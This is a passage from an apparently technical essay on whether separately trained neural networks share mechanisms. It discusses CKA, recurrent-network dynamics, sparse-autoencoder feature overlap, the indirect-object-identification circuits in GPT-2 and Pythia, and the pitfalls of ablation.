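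Shared ancestry can also mislead us, as it can when researchers compare mammalian brain areas. If related species share a circuit only because they inherited it, we have no particular reason to expect a network trained on the same task to resemble them. Cao and Yamins present the principle as a heuristic and accept that a task may have more than one solution.

### Comparing the activity of two networks

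To test the principle, researchers need to measure how similar two networks are inside. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this by comparing which inputs produce similar activity in each network. It doesn't compare unit 7 in one network with unit 7 in the other, because the numbering of units is arbitrary.

A researcher gives both networks the same inputs, records a layer of each, and subtracts every unit's average. For inputs i and j, the researcher multiplies each unit's two activations together and adds up the products. This gives a similarity Kᵢⱼ for the first network and Lᵢⱼ for the second. Then

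CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum covers all pairs of inputs. CKA is 1 if the two tables of similarities are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. This is the linear version, which nearly everyone uses, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

We can compute CKA for the two linear networks that add two numbers, using the inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The hidden units of the first network hold x₁ and x₂, and those of the second hold 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂. In the first network, the similarity between (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 1 − 1 = 0. In the second, these inputs produce hidden activity of (3, 2) and (1, 0), so their similarity is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3. Over all pairs, CKA is 0.72, although the two networks give the same output for every input.

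| Hidden units | Output | CKA with the first adding network |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 0.72 |
| nine copies of x₁ and one of x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 0.78 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2 | x₁ + x₂ | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |

CKA ignores the order of the units, the overall scale of their activity, and any rotation or reflection that mixes them. In the third row, which is a rotation, the second unit contributes nothing to the output, whereas each unit in the original network carries one of the two inputs. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that the units play the same roles. The network in the last row has the same hidden layer as the first but uses it to subtract instead of add. CKA misses this difference because it ignores what later layers do with the activity it compares.

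Larger networks have the same problem. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers altered several layers of a model to obtain CKA scores they had chosen in advance, while barely changing what the model did.

### Recurrent networks with shared dynamics

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it computes a new list of activations, called its state, from the previous state and the current input. Its algorithm therefore depends on how its state changes over time, which CKA doesn't measure.

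In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues compared geometry with dynamics in 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. They used every combination of four network designs, two versions of the function f, three sizes and four strengths of penalty on large weights, and trained each from 30 random starts.

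In one task, the network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and has to keep reporting the latest pulse on each. A typical network stored each of the eight possible combinations as a stable fixed point, a state the network stays in until a new pulse arrives and returns to after a small disturbance. Unstable fixed points between these states directed the network from one memory to another.

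The researchers compared the networks' geometry using SVCCA, which looks for directions in which two networks' activity is strongly correlated. On this measure, networks clustered by design and by their activation function f. The researchers then mapped each network's dynamics by nudging its state away from each fixed point 100 times and recording where it ended up. These maps were very similar across all the designs.

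Some of this agreement comes from the task, because a network needs at least eight lasting states to hold eight combinations indefinitely. The similar routes between those states are better evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers also excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, though these were less than 10% of the total.

In another task, networks had to add up one noisy signal and ignore a second. All the designs used essentially the same strategy, but the simplest stored the running total along one direction of activity, while the more complex ones spread it over several. SVCCA was misleading here because it could rate trained networks as more similar to untrained ones than to trained networks with a different f. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that both networks can do the task.

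### Task difficulty in 3,400 networks

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested the contravariance principle directly with 3,400 recurrent networks. One of the four tasks was the memory task with pulses. In the others, networks compared two pulses separated by a delay, generated a wave of a requested frequency, or tracked a position from speed and direction. For each version of a task, the researchers trained 50 networks from different random starts and stopped once the error was low enough, so that all performed about equally well.

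They measured variation in three ways:

- **Behaviour.** They doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay in the comparison task, and measured how much the networks' errors varied.
- **Dynamics.** They fitted a matrix A to each network that predicts its next state from its recent ones. The distance between networks X and Y was the smallest value of ‖A_X − C·A_Y·C⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C, where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
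- **Weights.** They reordered one network's units to bring its recurrent weights as close as possible to the other's, and measured the remaining distance.

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay, or requiring an extra output. These changes all fit Cao and Yamins's definition, since a network that can handle three channels can also handle two. But each extra channel could also have multiplied the possible solutions, as sorting did for the adding machine, so the result doesn't follow from the definition alone.

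| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalties that simplify the weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Increasing the difficulty made the networks' dynamics more alike in all four tasks, as Cao and Yamins would expect, but the networks didn't become identical. The distances between different networks were on average about ten times as large as the distances between two samples of activity from the same network, which Huang and colleagues used to estimate the noise in their measure.

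The networks' weights became less alike as tasks got harder. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to feature learning, which is how much a network changes its internal features during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Harder tasks moved the weights further from their starting values, so different networks could end up further apart. Increasing feature learning directly affected dynamics and weights in the same way as making tasks harder.

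Some of the difference in weights may also be trivial relabelling, because the researchers' measure accounts for reordered units but not for the sign reversals that tanh networks also permit.

Stronger feature learning also made the networks' behaviour on longer trials more varied, even as their dynamics during ordinary trials became more alike. Huang and colleagues suspect that these networks had fitted their training trials too closely. Networks with similar dynamics under some conditions can therefore behave differently under others. Turner (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, likewise found that testing networks beyond their training conditions revealed differences between them.

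The effect of size seems to contradict Cao and Yamins's advice to use networks that are only just large enough. A larger network has more possible solutions, but Huang and colleagues measured the solutions that training produced, which may be more consistent even when more solutions are possible. They also held the strength of feature learning constant, whereas in ordinary recurrent networks extra width tends to weaken it, which can make the dynamics more varied.

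The penalties made networks more alike on all three measures. One favoured recurrent weights built from a few simple patterns, and the other pushed many weights to zero. Both probably removed activity that the task didn't need. Similarly, a preference for small weights narrows the choice among linear networks with identical outputs.

Huang and colleagues didn't find the same pattern with SVCCA, which measures similarity in geometry. SVCCA similarity didn't change consistently with difficulty, size, feature learning or the penalties. A researcher who had used only SVCCA might have concluded that difficulty has no reliable effect.

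Factors other than task difficulty also affect how much solutions vary. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that some networks trained on a simple arithmetic task relied on the timing of oscillations and others on fixed points. The study suggests that a harder version of the task might allow less variety. But it also notes that the three-channel memory task, which is not very difficult, produces more uniform solutions, and it leaves the reason open. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on a single task also developed several internal structures, although one feature of how they produced a particular rhythm was largely the same across training runs.

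### What a hard task can guarantee

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems about networks with many layers. They call the match between two layers weak if a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activity into the other's. In a strong match, each unit also has its own counterpart, whose total before f is applied is the same apart from scaling.

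Their first theorem shows when weak matches in two successive layers force a strong match in the earlier one. It depends on ReLU's bend at zero. Suppose the units in one network have totals x₁ and x₂, and those in another have x₁ + x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Before ReLU, a linear map can convert either pair into the other. After ReLU, the first network's activity bends where x₁ or x₂ is zero, and the second's bends where x₁ and x₂ are equal or opposite. A linear map can't move these bends. So if the next layers also match weakly, and both networks use all their units, the units in the earlier layer must match individually.

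Real networks may have units they don't need, so the theorem gives a minimum:

share of units with a counterpart ≥ m/d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the fewest units a network of that design needs to do the task. If the layer has 100 units and the task requires 60, at least 60% of the units have counterparts. If five are enough, the theorem guarantees only 5%.

A second theorem covers minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two minimal networks match weakly in their final layers, they also match strongly in the earlier layers, except for special combinations of weights that a random choice would almost never produce. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

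The theorems apply only under demanding conditions. Two networks can choose the same answers without matching weakly at the final layer, as the Clock and Pizza networks do when they give the right answer different scores. Nobody has established how close large networks or brains are to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that language models must use much of the capacity they gain as they grow, because they keep improving, but leave the measurement to future work. Yamins and Nayebi also don't know whether training tends to produce the exceptional weights, though they see no reason it should.

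Ablation can affect two networks differently even when they match strongly. For ReLU networks, Yamins and Nayebi count two units as counterparts even if their totals before the ReLU have opposite signs. The networks that compute f(x) − f(x − 1) and 1 + f(−x) − f(1 − x), where f is the ReLU function, therefore match strongly but respond differently to ablation.

Yamins and Nayebi also explain why CKA can make networks that do the same thing look very different. Extra copies of a unit, like the nine copies of x₁ in the adding network, change the CKA score without adding anything useful. This may help explain why different measures disagree about which models resemble the brain. Yamins and Nayebi cite Soni and colleagues, who found a correlation of only 0.64 between scores from CKA and a closely related measure across a range of models.

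### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The contravariance principle concerns systems that do the same task. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that as large vision and language models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the reasoning that pictures and texts are different products of one underlying reality, so models that learn enough about either should come to reflect that reality's structure.

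Huh and colleagues compared which inputs different models represent as similar, and found that agreement between models tended to increase with their capability. One comparison uses pictures with captions. For each picture, a researcher finds the ten other pictures that a vision model places nearest to it and the ten other captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. With 1,000 pictures, chance would give an overlap of about 1%.

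Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that model size distorts such comparisons in two ways. The first is width. If two networks with p units each have unrelated random activity, their linear CKA on 1,000 inputs will be close to p/(1,000 + p). That is 0.09 for 100 units, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.8 for 4,000, so wider networks look more alike even when their activity is unrelated.

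The second is depth, because researchers often report the best score among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If each pair had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a misleadingly high score, at least one would occur 13% of the time for the smaller models and 90% for the larger. Layers in real models aren't independent, but comparing more pairs still makes a misleadingly high score more likely.

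Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which inputs went with which activity and measuring the scores that arose by chance. After the correction, most of the upward trend disappeared for CKA, SVCCA and another measure of overall geometry. The trend remained for measures of shared neighbours, so larger models increasingly placed the same inputs near each other, but not at increasingly similar distances. They therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. They see this as a refinement of the original, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

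Later work disputes how to interpret this result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale. One depends only on which inputs are near each other, while the other also depends on the distances between them, so the contrast may not be simply between local and global structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the highest score among many layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The evidence for increasing agreement about neighbours has held up better than the evidence for a common overall geometry, but Gröger and colleagues' correction doesn't rule out a common geometry.

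Convergence also wouldn't show why models' representations are similar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations needn't reflect a single underlying reality, since models might also share spurious correlations. For example, if most photographs of cows show grass and most texts about cows mention it, image and text models could both represent cows and grass as closely related without representing what a cow is. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would need to examine how models use their representations in tasks.

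Even perfect agreement about neighbours would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so a Clock network and a Pizza network that use the same frequencies can place the same numbers close together but combine them differently. By contrast, the recurrent networks that remembered pulses had similar dynamics but different geometry. A vision model and a language model might both represent a cow as more like a horse than a lorry, but one computes this from pixels and the other from words. To find out whether two models use the same mechanism, researchers have to identify the parts of each that produce its behaviour and check whether intervening on them has the same effect in both.

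## Which components recur in separately trained language models

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott asks when two models have the same circuit. His example is Pythia-14M, a small language model with six layers and four attention heads in each layer. Suppose a researcher finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 connect adjectives to the nouns they describe. If someone retrained the model from new random weights, there would be little reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this again, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

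### What makes two components the same

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, since no two brains are identical. They match cells across animals by what the cells do, how they connect and how they develop. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five similar axes for matching components across language models. Trott tried two of them, development and position, on attention heads that attend to the previous token.

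| Axis | What two matching components share | Result for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | they do the same job | similar attention patterns, no causal test |
| Development | they form at a similar point in training | yes, after about 2 billion tokens |
| Position | they sit at a similar depth in the network | only partly |
| Relations | they connect to similar components | not tested |
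| Configuration | they have a similar geometry, for example in their weights | not tested |

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two components have to match. Similarity on the other axes can still make a match more convincing. Induction heads match across models on several axes. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, so if "Marie Curie" appears early in a text, the head raises the probability of "Curie" the next time "Marie" appears. Researchers have found heads that do this in models of many sizes. They form at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and they all depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

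For his own test, Trott used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine training runs of each size from different random seeds. (A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights.) He gave the models English stories and scored each head by

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the share of attention that the head directs from token i to token j, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. If a head gives the previous token 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 of its attention in a four-token sentence, it scores 0.9.

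In all four sizes, high-scoring heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads scored higher. The heads' positions were less predictable. In Pythia-14M, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

The timing is less precise than the statistics suggest. The correlation between the curves of two runs averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. But any two curves that stay near zero and then rise once to a plateau will correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later. Trott also had few measurements after step 1,000. As he acknowledges, a head that attends to the previous token may not affect the model's predictions, so the results don't establish that the heads share a function.

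### Near-identical scores and different rules

Before asking which components two models share, we need to know whether they really behave alike. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that a standard test can be misleading. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, meaning that they trained each copy further on a new task. The copies began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

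The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average, whereas two models with 84% accuracy and independent errors would agree on about 72%.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This gives the wrong answer for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

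| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| All examples where shared words mislead | 5% | 55% |
| Examples with subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% |

Guessing would score 50% on the examples in the last two rows, so a copy that scored 0% on the swapped sentences was consistently applying a wrong rule. The best copies must have been using something other than that rule at least some of the time.

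This difference in behaviour corresponds to a difference in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that generalized well and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins. A basin is a region of possible weights where the error is low, surrounded by weights where it is higher. So the 100 copies may include two realizers of the standard task, though the two behave differently on sentences with swapped words.

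BERT is a small, old model, and its range of scores may not be typical of newer ones. But Zhao and colleagues (2025), whom Trott cites, found that the mechanisms and behaviours of models trained from different seeds can still fall into two distinct groups. Trott compares this to Pythia-14M's previous-token heads, which tended to appear in one of two layers.

### Neurons that fire on the same text

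In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues looked for matching neurons (individual hidden units) across five replications of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Other researchers had trained the replications with the same design and training data but different seeds. Gurnee and colleagues chose these conditions because they favour similarity, so models that differ in more than their seeds should have even less in common.

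They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and recorded each neuron's activation. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activation correlated with it most strongly. Some of these matches would arise by chance, so they also needed a baseline. They mixed the neurons in each layer of the other models at random, which is roughly a rotation, and found the best match among the mixtures. The neuron's excess correlation was

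average best match among real neurons − average best match among random mixtures

If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.80 among real neurons and 0.25 among mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 universal, though they said there was no principled threshold.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 (1.27%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) and higher in the small GPT-2 (4.16%). A neuron with a close match in one model usually had close matches in all the others, and the matching neurons tended to be at similar depths.

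Universal neurons also tended to be easier to interpret. Most stay off for nearly all text and fire strongly in particular cases. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, one fires in medical writing, and some fire on words that begin with a certain letter. Another reduces the probability that the model predicts a year between 1700 and 2050.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating the universal neurons changed the models' predictions more than ablating other neurons. This is evidence that these neurons contribute to what the models do and don't merely respond to the same text. The paper also reports that universal neurons appear early in training and mostly remain universal, especially in the later layers.

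The rest of each network may still compute the same thing, despite the low percentages. The two linear networks that add numbers have no matching units in some versions, although a simple change of coordinates converts one into the other. Gurnee and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Li and colleagues, which found that trained networks learned the same sets of directions overall but divided them differently among their units. So researchers may need to look for directions instead of neurons to find what two models share.

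### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It is useful because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This may happen because a model represents more features than it has neurons. If only a few features are active at a time, an autoencoder might be able to separate them.

The autoencoder takes the activations x from one layer of a language model and converts them into a much longer list of numbers, f, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from that list. *BehaviorBox* (2025) gives a standard version:

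f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. Each entry in f is called a latent, and each latent has its own direction in activation space. The autoencoder learns by reducing a total such as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term measures the error in rebuilding x. The second penalizes the autoencoder for using many latents or large values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

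Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). It can rebuild the activation (0.7, 0.7) by setting the first two latents to 0.7 or by setting the third to 1. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 1.4λ for the first and λ for the second, so training favours using the third latent alone.

Researchers often treat the latents as the features the language model uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed.

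The order of latents is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one autoencoder with a different latent in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the weights that read from the model and once with the weights that rebuild its activations. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

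Only 42% of the latents were shared. Differences in order or scale can't explain the mismatch, because the pairing allows for reordering and the training method fixes the length of each latent's direction. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them.

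Many of the unmatched latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Their similarity was only 0.10. By contrast, the latents in a pair with a similarity of 0.97 both responded to adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes". An interpretable latent may therefore be missing from another, equally good autoencoder.

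The overlap also depends on the autoencoder. It was lower for larger autoencoders and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose mainly used a type that keeps a fixed number of the most active latents instead of penalizing activity. The type with the penalty gave more consistent results, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

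Both autoencoders were trained on the same language model, so their disagreement isn't evidence about whether separately trained models differ. But if autoencoders trained on two separate models shared 40% of their latents, that would be about as much agreement as Paulo and Belrose found between two autoencoders trained on one model. Researchers therefore need a same-model comparison before they can attribute a mismatch to differences between the models.

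Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses. A function can appear to have two realizers because researchers used two autoencoders, much as it can appear to have the same realizer in two species because the brain areas share a name.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

Attention heads give clearer results than neurons or latents, partly because researchers have worked out what some of them contribute to a particular task. In indirect object identification, a model has to continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", who is the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this and identified 26 attention heads of seven types. The main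 steps are:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, use that information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the end of the sentence as the prediction.

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria: whether it behaves like the whole model, includes every component involved, and leaves out components that aren't needed. It did well on these tests but not perfectly. The whole model also makes mistakes on the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured its accuracy at 79.7%.

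### The same steps with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether the circuit was the same in other models and at other stages of training. They used Pythia because its developers saved 154 copies of each model over 300 billion tokens of training. For each copy, a program estimated how much each connection mattered and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

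Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, at about the time the models learned the task. But individual heads didn't always keep the same function. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Successor heads, another type, continue sequences, for example by raising the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday". The main successor head in Pythia-160M, in layer 5, lost this behaviour late in training as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance stayed stable as heads replaced one another.

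To see whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured the importance of each step by path patching. They altered the output of one group of heads, let the change reach only a chosen group of later heads, and measured how much less the model favoured "Mary" over "John". They divided that drop by the drop from altering everything that could influence the later heads. If altering all the inputs to the name movers reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 4 points, and altering only those from the S-inhibition heads reduced it by 3, the S-inhibition heads would score 75%.

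The scores stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. Most were above 50%, and the heads that directly produce the answer scored above 70%. So the steps that mattered at the end of training had mattered since the circuit formed. But Tigges and colleagues designed the measure around the circuit they found in the finished model. Even at a score of 70%, a model could have used other routes to the answer, and those routes could have changed without affecting the score much.

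A list of the heads in Pythia-160M's circuit at 10 billion training tokens would have been outdated by 50 billion, while a description of the circuit's steps would have stayed accurate much longer. But the change in heads isn't strong evidence of multiple realization. If one name mover replaces another and both copy names in the same way, the change resembles moving a timing circuit from one part of a fish's brain to another. The evidence would be stronger if the new head chose the name by a different method.

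The differences between GPT-2 and Pythia are more promising:

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Name-mover heads copy the right name | yes | yes |
| S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name | yes | yes |
| Duplicate-token heads take part | yes | not in the 160M model, but in larger ones |
| Effect of copy-suppression heads | make the right answer less likely | make the wrong answer less likely |

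Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a word that has already appeared in the text and that earlier layers strongly predict. In GPT-2 small, that word is usually the right answer, "Mary", so these heads hinder the model. In Pythia, both names are already strong candidates when the information reaches these heads. The heads lower the probability of "John" because it has appeared more often, and this helps the model. We therefore can't tell what such a head contributes to the task without knowing what the rest of the network passes to it.

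Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied only one family of models, on simple tasks that even small models can learn. Harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Circuits in larger models also contained more components, so two models that follow the same steps may use different numbers of attention heads for each step.

### Comparing two models without interpreting either

Finding the circuit in GPT-2 small took a lot of work, and researchers can't repeat that work for every model and task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. It starts from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

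To apply this, they make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its performance on the task. The variants should still use the same algorithm, since those components aren't part of it. They then compare activations by measuring how well a linear map converts one network's activity into another's. Model X should be no closer to its own variants than to model Y if the two models use the same algorithm, but should usually be closer to its own variants if they use different ones.

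Each round makes this comparison once from X's side and once from Y's. The score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

1 − |c/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and c counts how often a model was at least as close to its own variant as to the other model. With ten rounds there are 20 comparisons. If the model's own variant is closer in all 20, the score is 0. If it is closer in 19, the score is 0.1, and if it is closer in ten, which is what we would expect from chance, the score is 1.

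The formula can mislead when X's variants are all very similar to X, but Y's differ so much from Y that Y is closer to X than to any of them. X would then be closer to its own variant than to Y every time, while Y would never be closer to its own variant than to X. This also gives ten out of 20 and a score of 1, so it would be useful to report the two halves of the count separately.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six programs to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list, and the other two look for repeated numbers without sorting. One of those two replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list. For example, the list 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1, which has no repeats, while 1, 2, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1, which has one.

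The researchers turned each program into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it that had to follow the same steps, with two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer. All 600 networks got at least 96% of the lists right. Congruity was high between networks built from the same program, averaged 0.43 between networks built from different sorting programs, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and non-sorting networks. The method therefore separated the algorithms and detected that the sorting programs had a step in common. These networks are a clear case of multiple realization, though the researchers created it on purpose.

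Sun and Toneva next compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the families. Pythia models of very different sizes therefore looked equivalent, as the circuits found by Tigges and colleagues would suggest. But Pythia-160M was unusually similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

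In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's activity when it was naming a word's part of speech with its activity when it was predicting the next token in ordinary text. Congruity averaged 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

Sun and Toneva also prove limits on what similar activity can establish. One of their results has the form

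ε ≥ (d − e) / (L + 1)

Here ε is the distance between the sets of networks that implement the two interpretations, and d is the difference between the two models' activity. The term e allows for differences in the models' outputs and errors in the linear approximation, and L measures how much a small change in a circuit can change the activity. A large enough difference in activity rules out close equivalence. For example, if d is 10, e is 2 and L is 3, then ε must be at least 2.

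The reverse inference is weaker when the interpretations are very abstract, because very different networks can fit the same interpretation. Sun and Toneva's limit accounts for this by including how much the networks that fit each interpretation can differ. They accept that equivalence is always relative to a level of abstraction, which is the problem of grain again.

The level of abstraction also explains why two studies describe the same circuits differently. Tigges and colleagues emphasize that Pythia identifies indirect objects in much the same steps as GPT-2. Sun and Toneva cite the same work as evidence that the two families use different circuits. Both descriptions are accurate because the families share name-mover and S-inhibition heads but differ in how copy suppression affects the answer.

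This difference in circuits may not explain the low congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia. The two families learned from different text and represent word order differently, so their activity could differ even if they used identical steps. In the list experiment, the variants of each program had different sizes and weights, but in the name experiment they were copies of each model with some heads altered, which makes it easier for a model to resemble its own variants more closely than it resembles another model. Training GPT-2's design on Pythia's data would help separate these explanations. A wider comparison would also need models that aren't transformers, since a recurrent network has no attention heads to move names and would have to choose between "John" and "Mary" with different parts.

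## Identifying a function by its components inside one network

Researchers usually attribute a function to the components of a network that are active during a behaviour, or whose ablation impairs it. Neuroscientists reason similarly when they link a brain area to speech because it is active when people talk, or because people who lose it stop talking. This inference can fail even within a single artificial network, where researchers can read every weight and activation and repeat every experiment.

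### Where the inference can fail

A component can be active during a behaviour even if nothing uses that activity. The electric fish *Sternopygus* has neurons that could guide jamming avoidance, but it doesn't avoid jamming. In one of the linear networks that add two numbers, a hidden unit varies with the inputs but has no effect on the output.

Ablation is better evidence, but the output can depend on a component that doesn't perform the function. Yavuz (2026) describes a clear case in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right option's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for reworded questions and for ten new ones. By the usual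 standards, they look like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, instead of setting them to zero. If the neurons held information about a particular city, this should have disrupted the answer, but it changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, typically within 0.12 of their average, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model needs this steady signal to answer correctly, but the signal doesn't indicate which city is right.

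An ablation that has no effect can be misleading too, because the network may contain another component that can do the same job.

### Two parts that can each do the job

Suppose a network has to output 1 when its input x is 1, and 0 when x is 0. Two hidden units, a and b, each copy x, and the output is

y = f(a + b) − f(a + b − 1)

where f is the ReLU function. When x is 1, the two units total 2, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. With only one unit left, the total is 1 and the output is 1 − 0, which is still 1.

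| Units removed | a | b | Output when x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When either of two units can produce an output without the other, a researcher who ablates only one at a time will see no effect and may conclude that neither is involved. But if both are removed first, restoring either one restores the output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that this kind of redundancy hides components from methods that search for a circuit by corrupting parts of the network.

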